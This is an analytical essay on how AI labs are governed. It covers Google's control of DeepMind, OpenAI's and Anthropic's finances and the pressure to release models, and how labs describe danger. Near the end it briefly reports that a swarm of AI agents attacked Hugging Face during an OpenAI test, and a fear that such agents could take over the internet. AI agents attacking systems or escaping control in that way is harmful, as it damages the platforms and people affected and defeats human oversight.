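The events of November 2023 also fit both criticisms. OpenAI's board was too weak to enforce its decision, and in trying to do so, it lost most of the directors who had wanted a stronger check on Altman. A guardian can have enough power to start a damaging fight without having enough to win it. The criticisms conflict mainly over whether guardians should have more power or less.

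The evidence can't settle that. OpenAI's board tried once to overrule the lab's leadership, Anthropic's trust has never publicly done so, and the Foundation in its present form is about a year old. An ice cream maker with a different kind of mission adds little evidence. Fried and Reiter wrote five months before Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that the trust has no say in strategy and that founders and employees can overrule it. Both facts make the trustees less likely to wreck the company through an eccentric reading of its mission, but more likely to do nothing when they should intervene.

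The kind of power a safety body holds may matter more than the amount. Anthropic's trustees can change who sits on the board, a drastic step that could turn a disagreement about a single model into a fight over who runs the company. OpenAI's safety committee can delay a model's release without removing anyone from their job. A delay is easier to explain to employees, costs investors less and is simpler to reverse if the committee turns out to be wrong. That makes the committee's power easier to use than the trustees' power, but its members would still need to be independent enough to use it, and they are less independent than Anthropic's trustees.

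## What changes when a lab becomes part of a larger company?

Besides who controls them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet differ in their founders, products and legal histories, any of which could explain why one is more careful than another. Comparing a lab with its own past is more informative, since many of the people and much of the research carry over when a larger company takes it in. DeepMind has gone through this change over twelve years. xAI and Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, went through it much faster.

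### The promised ethics board

Cai (2026) reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Google has gradually reduced DeepMind's autonomy since buying the lab in 2014. Google paid around $650 million, according to a related story by Cai. The founders also asked Google to keep the lab's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board, which would reportedly control any human-level AI that DeepMind built.

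DeepMind had no such board as an independent company. It had ordinary venture investors, and nothing in its legal form put a mission ahead of their returns. On paper, then, the sale increased oversight of the lab.

Google never published the names of the board's members. A group met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, to discuss how to oversee DeepMind's work, but this seems to have been the only meeting. By the end of the year Musk had helped found OpenAI as a rival, so Google had good reason not to share its plans with him again. Other labs that want outside overseers will face the same problem, because people who know enough about advanced AI to supervise one lab often have a stake in another.

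The promise was also hard to enforce. Google had made it to the people who sold the company, who could in principle have insisted on it, but they now worked for Google and relied on it for staff and computers. Outsiders didn't know the terms, so they couldn't press for them either.

### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders then tried to win back some independence. In talks that lasted years, code-named Project Mario, they proposed a more separate company with three board members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside both. Sebastian Mallaby recounts the episode in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Demis Hassabis.

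If a board like this decided by simple majority, five votes would carry a decision, so the lab and its owner would each need the support of two of the three outsiders. If Alphabet wanted to put a new model into its search engine and DeepMind's members thought the model unsafe, Alphabet would have to persuade two outsiders before going ahead. That is a weaker check than Anthropic's trust, but much stronger than anything DeepMind has had since.

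The founders also suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build.

Google refused mainly because it was paying for the lab. It had bought DeepMind and covered its losses, about £477 million in 2019 alone, and it told the founders that their structure made no sense given how much it had spent. The objection had some merit. With three votes in nine, Alphabet would have carried the losses without being able to direct the work, and its shareholders could fairly have asked what they were getting. DeepMind would also have still needed several hundred million pounds from Alphabet the next year, even after outvoting it.

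In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that its talks with Google about gaining more independence had ended. A council of mostly senior Google executives took over ethical oversight of its work. The lab kept its name, its London office and a good deal of day-to-day freedom, but all of this now depended on Google's consent.

### The merger with Google Brain

Google had a second AI lab, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had helped to start in 2011. In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and caught Google off guard, Sundar Pichai merged it with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Speed was an official purpose of the merger. Pichai said that combining the teams would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023), and *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023) promised both faster progress and safe, responsible development.

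The merger changed how researchers worked. Hassabis, who had designed video games before he founded DeepMind, brought in that industry's "strike team", a group that works on shared code towards a defined result. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, credits this method with helping Google's Gemini models to outrank OpenAI's within two and a half years. But PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* relays a 2024 report, based on interviews with about two dozen employees, that the combined lab was having growing pains.

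Hassabis gained authority in the merger, even if DeepMind lost some ground to Google. He had run one of Google's two main AI labs, and now he ran both. If he wanted safety to shape the models that billions of people would use, he was better placed to do that in 2023 than in 2021. But Cai reports that he handed the management of Gemini to deputies soon after getting it started, so it is unclear how much he used his position.

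The lab gained one published commitment and lost another after the merger. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published its first safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for. In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) traces a union drive among the lab's London staff to that decision.

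### Who ran DeepMind before August 2026?

Employees disagreed about what changed when Hassabis became chairman on August 5, 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that without a chief executive of its own, the lab was partly being absorbed into the rest of the company. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Some colleagues interpreted Kavukcuoglu's title of senior vice president the same way, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

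Google disputed this. A spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a staff meeting that daily work would go on as before.

A third view is that the announcement changed very little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab. The Information took this view, and 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务* quotes Mallaby as calling the change a formal confirmation of existing facts. The dates support them, since Kavukcuoglu had overseen Gemini's development for more than a year, according to Cai, and had become Google's chief AI architect in 2025, responsible for putting Gemini into the company's products.

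This is probably right, but it isn't reassuring. If the title only made an existing arrangement official, the founder most associated with DeepMind's caution had lost day-to-day control of its most important model long before the company said so. An outsider relying on the lab's organisation chart in early 2026 would have been wrong about who was in charge.

Google had practical reasons to bring the leadership together. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), the two old labs kept working on separate continents after the merger, which slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places. The article dates Kavukcuoglu's move to California to 2026, while Cai dates it to 2025. A lab that can't decide quickly may also be slow to fix a safety problem, so concentrating authority isn't bad for safety in itself.

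The priorities of the people with authority matter more. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu has the final say on DeepMind's major decisions, and Cai describes him as more attuned to commercial needs than Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu was already the lab's main contact with Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to other businesses. Google Cloud's leaders expected his appointment to ease their quarrels with DeepMind over Google's scarce AI chips. Cai doesn't say how, but one obvious way would be for DeepMind to give in more often.

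Sergey Brin has also become more influential, although he holds no executive title. He told hundreds of employees in April 2026 that the lab must move faster, and according to one of Cai's sources he pushed resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* relays a report, based on a dozen people familiar with the company, that the overhaul secures his return. Brin has this influence because people at Google defer to a founder whose votes help control the company. DeepMind's staff have no comparably influential person arguing for delay, unless Hassabis does so as chairman.

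Researchers whose work had nothing to do with Gemini probably had the most to lose. Some had reported to Dean and to Oriol Vinyals, who both left in the reshuffle. Cai describes these researchers' freedom to choose their own research as rare. Google did not immediately say what would happen to their projects.

### The responsibility team moves out

In August 2026 Google told staff that it would move DeepMind's AI responsibility unit, about 90 people, into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The unit tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Google turned down some who asked to join research groups that were staying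 in the lab, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) also reports a concern that the unit would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

Google reasoned that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products. A company that puts the same model into search, email and phones does need people who can check all of those products. A tester inside the lab may know a model well and still miss a danger that appears only when the company connects the model to a billion inboxes.

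When a lab joins a larger company, whether its testers work inside or outside the lab affects both their access to models and their independence from the people who build them. Inside the lab, they can examine a model while it is still training, and they may hear informally that an engineer has given it a new ability. But they may also report to the person whose launch they are delaying. A team outside the lab avoids that pressure, and banks separate auditors from traders partly for this reason.

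The auditors, however, usually report to a committee of the board. Google's testers will report to executives whose job includes presenting the company well to governments, and who would be very reluctant to announce that a new model helps with weapons. The team may therefore escape pressure from Gemini's managers but face pressure from these executives. Google could have given the team independence without this conflict by putting it under a board committee.

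Google argued almost the opposite two years earlier. In *Building for our AI future* (2024), it said it was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both arguments are reasonable, but each time Google gave closeness of some kind as the benefit, and it could decide which kind mattered without anyone else's agreement.

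Google had also moved a similar team to global affairs in 2022, when it put Responsible Innovation, then its main internal watchdog on AI ethics, in the division's compliance unit. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than preventing harm to consumers. By early 2024 the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, though a spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form, according to OODA Loop. The 2026 team may fare better because it runs tests that Google's safety framework depends on, and these are harder to drop quietly than ethical advice.

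In July, a few weeks before the transfer, Helen King, the lab's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if a model reached a critical level of capability without adequate safeguards, "then we would not be launching". She added that no model had reached that level. The commitment may well survive the reorganisation, but the people who would find the problem now work in a different part of Google from Kavukcuoglu, who would have to stop the launch.

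### xAI and Inflection

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees without buying the company. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use Inflection's models.

| | DeepMind | xAI | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | An ordinary company before and after the sale | Dropped its benefit-corporation status in 2024, nearly two years before SpaceX bought it | Stayed a public benefit corporation, while most of its staff left for Microsoft, an ordinary company |
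| Safety staff | Google moved teams into the lab in 2024 and about 90 people out in 2026 | Several left in the weeks before the deal | Microsoft did not say how many it hired |
| Published commitments | Safety framework added in 2024, weapons pledge dropped in 2025 | Safety framework published in August 2025, before the deal | Inflection and Microsoft had both signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 |

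xAI is a poor test of what a parent company does, because Musk controlled both sides. Most of what a new owner might have taken away had also gone already. Its benefit-corporation status was gone, and it had missed its own deadline, in May 2025, for a finished safety framework. Within two weeks of the deal, former employees were telling The Verge that xAI had hardly any safety organisation left, which is too soon for SpaceX to have been the cause. If anything, the new parent might make xAI more careful in time. SpaceX launches satellites and astronauts for the American government, and a scandal over a chatbot could cost it business that xAI never had.

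Inflection shows that a company's legal form may offer little protection if its staff can leave. After Suleyman left for Microsoft, Inflection's directors had the same legal duties as before, but almost none of the people who had built its models still worked there. Those duties don't apply at the engineers' next employer. OpenAI's staff had threatened to move to Microsoft four months earlier.

Inflection's investors had little reason to object, since the licence money was enough to repay them. Britain's competition regulator later decided that hiring the team amounted to a merger, but allowed it because Inflection was too small a competitor for its loss to matter much. Competition regulators assess whether customers will have fewer choices, so the deal's effect on Inflection's mission as a public benefit corporation went unreviewed.

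As a founder of DeepMind, Suleyman was among those who sought an ethics board and a separate legal structure. He then set up Inflection as a public benefit corporation, the legal form Google had refused, but left after two years for a division of Microsoft. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and still struggled to turn Pi into a business, so he most likely left because it couldn't afford to stay at the frontier alone. It is hard to tell from outside whether he also changed his mind about governance.

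### Would the labs have changed anyway?

DeepMind has less freedom in 2026 than it had in 2014, but we can't simply blame Google's ownership, because much else changed in those years. The biggest change was more competition. When Google bought DeepMind, hardly anyone was selling general-purpose AI. By 2026, Google expected to spend up to $205 billion in a year on infrastructure, largely for AI, and was still months late with its flagship model.

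In principle, we can separate the effect of a new owner from that of competition by comparing a lab that joins a larger company with labs that face the same competition but stay independent. Suppose one lab joins a large company and cuts its testing before each release from twelve weeks to four, while a similar independent lab cuts its testing from twelve weeks to six over the same period. Competition could then account for six of the eight weeks the first lab cut, and the new owner for the other two.

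While OpenAI was independent, its leaders tried to end the nonprofit's control and removed the word "safely" from its mission. In 2024 it also broke up a team that worked on controlling very powerful AI, less than a year after creating it. So a lab can reorganize its safety staff or loosen its commitments without a parent company. Anthropic, also independent, has kept its governance trust. These two labs moved in different directions and are too few to provide a meaningful average, so they don't give a clear baseline for measuring what changes when a lab joins a larger company.

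DeepMind's ethics board lapsed after 2015, and Google rejected Project Mario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the commercial race that followed can't explain either event. Google's stated reason for rejecting the plan was that it was paying for the lab and expected to control it. The merger, the move to California and the pressure to concentrate on Gemini all came later, and Google's explanations for them mention speed or competitors. It seems likely that DeepMind lost its chance of an outside check because Google owned it, and that competition later gave Google a reason to use the control it had kept.

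The responsibility team's transfer is harder to attribute to competition. No deadline required it, and Google's reason had nothing to do with rivals. Still, a company in less of a hurry might have kept the testers close to model development.

The fair comparison for today's Google DeepMind is a struggling independent lab of 2026, rather than the small research company DeepMind was in 2013. Labs usually sell because they need money, and DeepMind needed a great deal. If it had refused Google in 2014, it would have had to find hundreds of millions of pounds a year elsewhere, perhaps from investors who wanted products much sooner. Inflection stayed independent for two years and then lost nearly all its staff. A struggling independent DeepMind might have been less careful than Google has been.

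### Hassabis's case for influence from inside

Hassabis spent years trying to get DeepMind a formal structure, and came to think that such structures matter less than he had supposed. He thinks someone with a trusted place inside a powerful company can do more for safety than a separate board or legal form could. The head of a lab chooses the projects and the people and is present when colleagues first propose something reckless, while a board meets a few times a year and hears about problems late.

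OpenAI's 2023 crisis supports his view, since the staff's loyalty mattered more than the board's formal control. If Project Mario had succeeded and the outsiders had later voted to stop a launch, the researchers might also have sided with whoever could pay them and supply the chips.

Hassabis used his position to turn down chances to make money. Around 2019 he declined an offer from OpenAI to create a joint venture, and he gave low priority to a project that would have applied AI to financial trading. Cai says he worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue. It is less clear that safety was the reason. Hassabis cares a great deal about science, and he might simply have found the trading project dull. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business.

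People with less standing have found it harder to influence Google from within. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes the months Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at the lab, spent trying to change the company's policy on government contracts. According to Nolan, he sought Jeff Dean's help, made no progress and resigned in June 2026. Dean left the company two months later. Turner's failure suggests that very few people can influence the company from inside, though it is weak evidence about what a founder could do.

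The more serious weakness in Hassabis's view is that influence belongs to a person. A safety committee with a veto keeps it after the chair retires. Kavukcuoglu, who took over Hassabis's duties, may share his convictions, but the job doesn't require him to. Outsiders also can't check influence as they can a rule. When Google DeepMind releases a model, nobody outside can tell whether Hassabis argued against it and lost, won some changes, or wasn't asked.

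The preference may also be partly personal. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography, finds that Hassabis's identity as a pure scientist is in tension with his desire for a pivotal role in the meeting of human and artificial minds. Anyone who expects to play such a role has a reason to trust his own judgement over a committee's. He could be right to, but a company can't count on his successors having equally good judgement.

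His recent proposals suggest he doesn't think influence is enough for the industry as a whole. In July 2026 he called for an American-led body to oversee AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerages regulate themselves under government supervision. 赵 reports that he has discussed the idea with politicians in several countries and wanted, as chairman, to have more time for such work. The body would place a formal check on every frontier lab, including his own, for which he couldn't get a nine-member board. Google's response to the plan will show more about his influence than his new title does, especially if the body ever asks Google to delay Gemini.

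## Does a parent company's money reduce commercial pressure?

Google refused DeepMind more independence because it was funding the lab. But that funding also let DeepMind spend years on games and biology research with little to sell, while OpenAI had to look for investors and then customers. If commercial pressure makes labs careless, a rich parent might make a lab safer even while taking away its control over its own decisions.

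### Why a rich parent might help

A lab has to pay for research long before it knows whether the work will succeed. A parent with a profitable main business can cover the cost, so the lab doesn't have to persuade outside investors every year. DeepMind spent several years on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and released its predictions for free in 2021. For more than a decade, Meta funded a research lab that published most of its work and had no products of its own to sell.

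A parent company's profits from its other businesses also help a lab survive delays. If testers find a problem a week before launch, the parent can still pay salaries and suppliers. The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe the situation of state-owned firms that overspend because they expect the government to cover their losses. Economists usually treat this as a source of waste. An embedded lab with a generous parent is in a similar position, but some spending that looks wasteful, such as paying for an extra month of testing, may be necessary for safety.

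### Why it might not

A parent also has a main business to protect. People can ask a chatbot questions they would once have typed into Google, so a rival's better chatbot threatens the advertising that funds the rest of Alphabet. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in an advertisement. Investors feared for the search business, which was worth far more than anything Bard could have earned.

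A lab can't refuse to help its parent company. Google merged its two AI labs within months of ChatGPT's release. Meta responded more drastically when its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new lab. That October, Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, including some in the research lab it had long supported.

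A parent company can be generous with a lab for years and then lose patience once it thinks its main business is in danger. We can judge from its profits whether it can afford to wait, but not whether it will want to.

### What an independent lab gains and owes

An independent lab has no search engine or social network to protect. It can choose its mission, stay out of markets it thinks harmful, and look for investors who accept those choices. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without promising to release a product soon.

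Most labs can't do this for long, because they need more money each year and investors compare them with their rivals. Customers can also leave. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relays a Reuters report on a draft of Anthropic's share filing, according to which nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue came from two customers and many of its largest customers had no long-term contract. If Anthropic held back a model while a rival released a better one, those customers could move within weeks.

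### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

The enormous net losses that both labs report are a poor guide to the pressure they are under. Both have raised money through agreements that investors can turn into shares, and accounting rules require a lab to record a loss when those future shares become more valuable, so a lab can report billions in losses because investors think it is doing well. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an adjustment of this kind, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Operating losses, which compare sales with the cost of running the business, are a better guide.

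Anthropic's recent figures come from its own filings. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders depend on newspapers that have seen its documents. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026) and *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026) report OpenAI's 2025 results from audited accounts that the Financial Times obtained. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports how much each lab raised from private investors.

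| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Operating loss in 2025 | $8.1 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Operating loss in the latest reported quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Private funding round in 2026 | $65 billion in May | $122 billion in March |
| Computing it has promised or plans to buy | $895 billion | $750 billion to $856 billion |

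The higher figure in OpenAI's range comes from a July presentation to investors, reported in Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The lower figure, which covers the period to 2030, comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

Anthropic is in the stronger position. In the first half of 2026 it took in $3.45 billion more cash than it spent, including on equipment, and it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Its stock market listing in November then raised $81.3 billion. It must pay $70 billion of its computing commitments within twelve months of the November filing. If quarterly sales stayed at the third quarter's $17 billion, they would bring in $68 billion over a year, and savings could cover the rest of Anthropic's costs for some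 time. It can therefore afford to hold a model back for a few months.

Anthropic would have much more trouble if it stopped growing. Its savings and the proceeds of the listing total less than a quarter of the $895 billion in commitments. Tully calculates that about 70% of its infrastructure deals by value can't be canceled, so Anthropic has to pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside the $895 billion. These contracts put little pressure on any single launch date, but they commit Anthropic to years of rapid expansion, which would conflict with a long halt if a safety problem called for one.

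OpenAI has less time. It had just over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, after using $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI expects to use $45 billion over the whole year, which would leave it with a little over $30 billion at the end of December without new money. In June, OpenAI forecast that it would use $57 billion in 2027.

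Investors have become harder to persuade. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and was still struggling to complete the round in early December. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) describes investors' complaints about opaque accounts and fast spending. In September OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was nearly $20 billion lower than it had indicated a month before. A lab in this position has a strong reason to release something impressive soon, and would find it hard to tell investors that its best model needs another three months of tests.

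Anthropic and OpenAI are both independent, so independence can't explain why one is under much more commercial pressure than the other. The amount of cash each company has explains more of the difference.

### How much can the parents afford?

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta don't publish a separate profit or loss for their AI labs as a whole, but their 2025 company results show what was left after paying for those labs. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived equipment, which at these companies is now mostly data centres and chips.

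| | Main source of profit | Operating profit in 2025 | Capital spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Advertising | $129 billion | $91 billion |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud computing | About $143 billion | About $118 billion, including leases |
| Meta | Advertising | $83 billion | $72 billion |

Alphabet could have taken on another lab with losses as large as OpenAI's and still made a profit of more than $100 billion. None of the three parent companies has to ask investors for money to keep its lab open, and in that sense a rich parent clearly does reduce commercial pressure.

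However, the parents are already spending heavily. Alphabet expected to spend up to $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than its entire operating profit the year before. Some of that infrastructure serves outside customers, including Anthropic, so Google DeepMind doesn't have to justify all of the spending. But executives who have put this much into AI will want the lab's models in their products quickly, and each increase in spending makes a late model more embarrassing.

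Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models while its own catch up, so a delay at Microsoft AI costs the company less. That may give Microsoft more reason to be patient with the lab, but it may also make the lab easier to cut.

### Independent labs rely on their rivals' owners

Much of the money and computing at independent labs comes from the same large companies. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google owned 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Amazon can own more than 12% because its 12% cap limits only when it can convert its notes into shares. Neither company's shares carry votes, so their influence comes mostly from other contracts.

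Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, regardless of how much it uses. This protects the suppliers from the cost of a delay. If Anthropic held back a model and needed fewer chips for three months, it would still have to pay Google for computers it wasn't using. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to launch even if its suppliers don't press for it.

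Google can apply pressure more directly because it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A delay that reduced sales might also postpone that money. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out the targets in its public filing, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing them. Amazon's funding depends partly on how much chip capacity Anthropic takes, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep expanding.

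The cloud companies also control much of Anthropic's access to customers. Sales through their marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and the cloud companies keep a fee. They can see Anthropic's prices on their platforms while selling their own models. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It also warned that they might put their own computing needs first. Google owns about an eighth of Anthropic, but if chips ran short, it would have to choose between Claude and its own Gemini models.

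Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. At 9%, a debt of $1 billion grows to about $1.4 billion in four years. Paying in notes lets Anthropic keep its cash now but makes it more dependent on later sales.

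SpaceX has unusual leverage over Anthropic because it owns xAI, a rival lab. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Elon Musk could take a large block of computing away from a competitor within a quarter, but SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year by doing so. The exit clause also helps Anthropic, which could drop this contract during a long pause but would have to keep paying Google and Amazon.

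OpenAI's closest ties are to Microsoft, which received a stake of about 27% in its operating company in 2025. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion that year, about half of its spending, according to 赵. A supplier that provides so much of a lab's computing could badly damage the lab by withdrawing it. In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, which left OpenAI freer to use other suppliers.

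None of these companies can order a release, but they can make waiting more expensive for an independent lab, and several would profit if a rival launched in the meantime.

### The cost of a three-month delay

Suppose an independent lab and an embedded lab each discover, a week before launch, that a new model is too good at breaking into computer systems. Both hold it back for three months. The sums below are roughly the size of Anthropic's and Alphabet's, but the percentages are guesses:

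- Each lab sells $17 billion of AI services a quarter, and the new model would have added $3 billion.
- While the labs wait, 5% of existing sales go to rivals.
- Neither company can cancel its computing, so its costs stay the same.
- The independent lab would otherwise have broken even, and it has $200 billion in cash.
- The embedded lab's parent would otherwise have made an operating profit of $32 billion. It also sells $70 billion of advertising a quarter and loses 1% of that as users try a rival's newer assistant.

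| | Independent lab | Embedded lab and its parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sales the new model would have added | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Existing AI sales lost | $0.85 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Advertising lost | None | $0.70 billion |
| Total cost | $3.85 billion | $4.55 billion |
| Operating result for the quarter | Loss of $3.85 billion | Profit of $27.45 billion |

The parent loses more money from the delay but still has a very profitable quarter. The independent lab makes a loss but uses only about 2% of its cash. On these assumptions, both can afford the delay.

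The delay costs an independent lab's owners more if the lab has to raise money soon. If it needs $50 billion the next quarter and the delay has cut its share price by 10%, it has to sell shares that would have been worth about $55.6 billion at the old price. Its existing owners lose an extra $5.6 billion, which is more than the direct cost of the delay. A lab with $200 billion in the bank could wait for the price to recover, but one with $30 billion, close to what OpenAI may have at the end of 2026, probably couldn't.

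For the embedded lab, the cost of the delay depends mostly on how much advertising revenue the parent loses. If it loses 10% instead of 1%, the cost rises to $10.85 billion, and some of the users who leave may never return. Executives who expect such losses will press the lab hard, however much money the company has.

Google could recover part of its loss in ways an independent lab usually can't. It could rent spare chips to its cloud customers, and if some Gemini users switched to Claude, it would benefit through its stake in Anthropic. The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro may be the better test of Google's patience. Alphabet could easily pay for the delay, but it also reshuffled the lab's leadership in the summer of 2026. The delay was at most one of several reasons for the reshuffle, but a lab leader who watched it would still have reason to think that a delay is risky for the person responsible,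 even when the company can afford it.

### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's new public shareholders can't outvote its founders, but they can lower the share price by selling. A lower price reduces employees' wealth and means Anthropic must give up more of the company the next time it sells shares to raise money. At the offer price of $83, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter sales. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day just above $97. These prices make sense only if buyers expect years of fast growth, and growth had already slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

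A listed company also has to publish its results every quarter. A private lab can explain a delay in confidence to a few large investors, who can't easily sell their shares. A listed lab's lost sales become public within months, perhaps before the company can safely describe the danger that caused the delay. If the danger is a flaw that criminals could exploit, executives may have to let the share price fall without fully explaining why.

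A stock market listing also relieves some pressure. Anthropic never has to repay the money it raised by selling shares, and it now depends less on a small group of backers. OpenAI has no public shareholders and is under more financial strain. One investor in both labs told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI", presumably because the two compete for the same money.

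Embedded labs' parent companies also have public shareholders, who don't always want faster development. In October 2025, Meta's shares fell 11% in a day after it raised its spending plans. Many of its investors would have preferred slower and cheaper AI development, which might also have been safer, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to proceed anyway.

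## How do the labs describe danger and safety to the public, investors and lawmakers?

A lab that warns about its own technology may scare investors away, or it may convince them that the technology is powerful. Lawmakers may respond with rules the lab dislikes or with rules it asked for. A lab therefore has reasons to speak differently to each audience, and what it tells one of them is weak evidence of what it believes.

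In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Mustafa Suleyman, then at Inflection, and Microsoft's chief technology officer signed too. Mark Zuckerberg did not. The five labs have since given fuller answers:

| | How bad could advanced AI be? | Why build it? | Who should set limits? |
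|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It could cause human extinction | To gain the benefits, stay ahead of authoritarian states and push rivals towards safer practices | Governments, with outside evaluators inside each lab |
| OpenAI | People could lose control of their future | To give people more power over their lives and speed up science | Shared standards, with proof of safeguards at each new level of capability |
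| Google DeepMind | It could cause human extinction | To advance science and medicine | An American-led industry body |
| Microsoft AI | It could escape human control | To provide medical care, clean energy and personal assistants | Developers, by limiting what they build |
| Meta | It raises "novel safety concerns" | To help people pursue their own goals | Mostly Meta itself |

### What each lab tells the public

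In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. His nearer-term fear is a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test in July 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

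Amodei builds AI despite its dangers because he thinks a careful lab at the front of the field can improve the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asks recruits who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also admits that it works best for the leading lab and that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so his safety argument also gives him a reason to build AI quickly.

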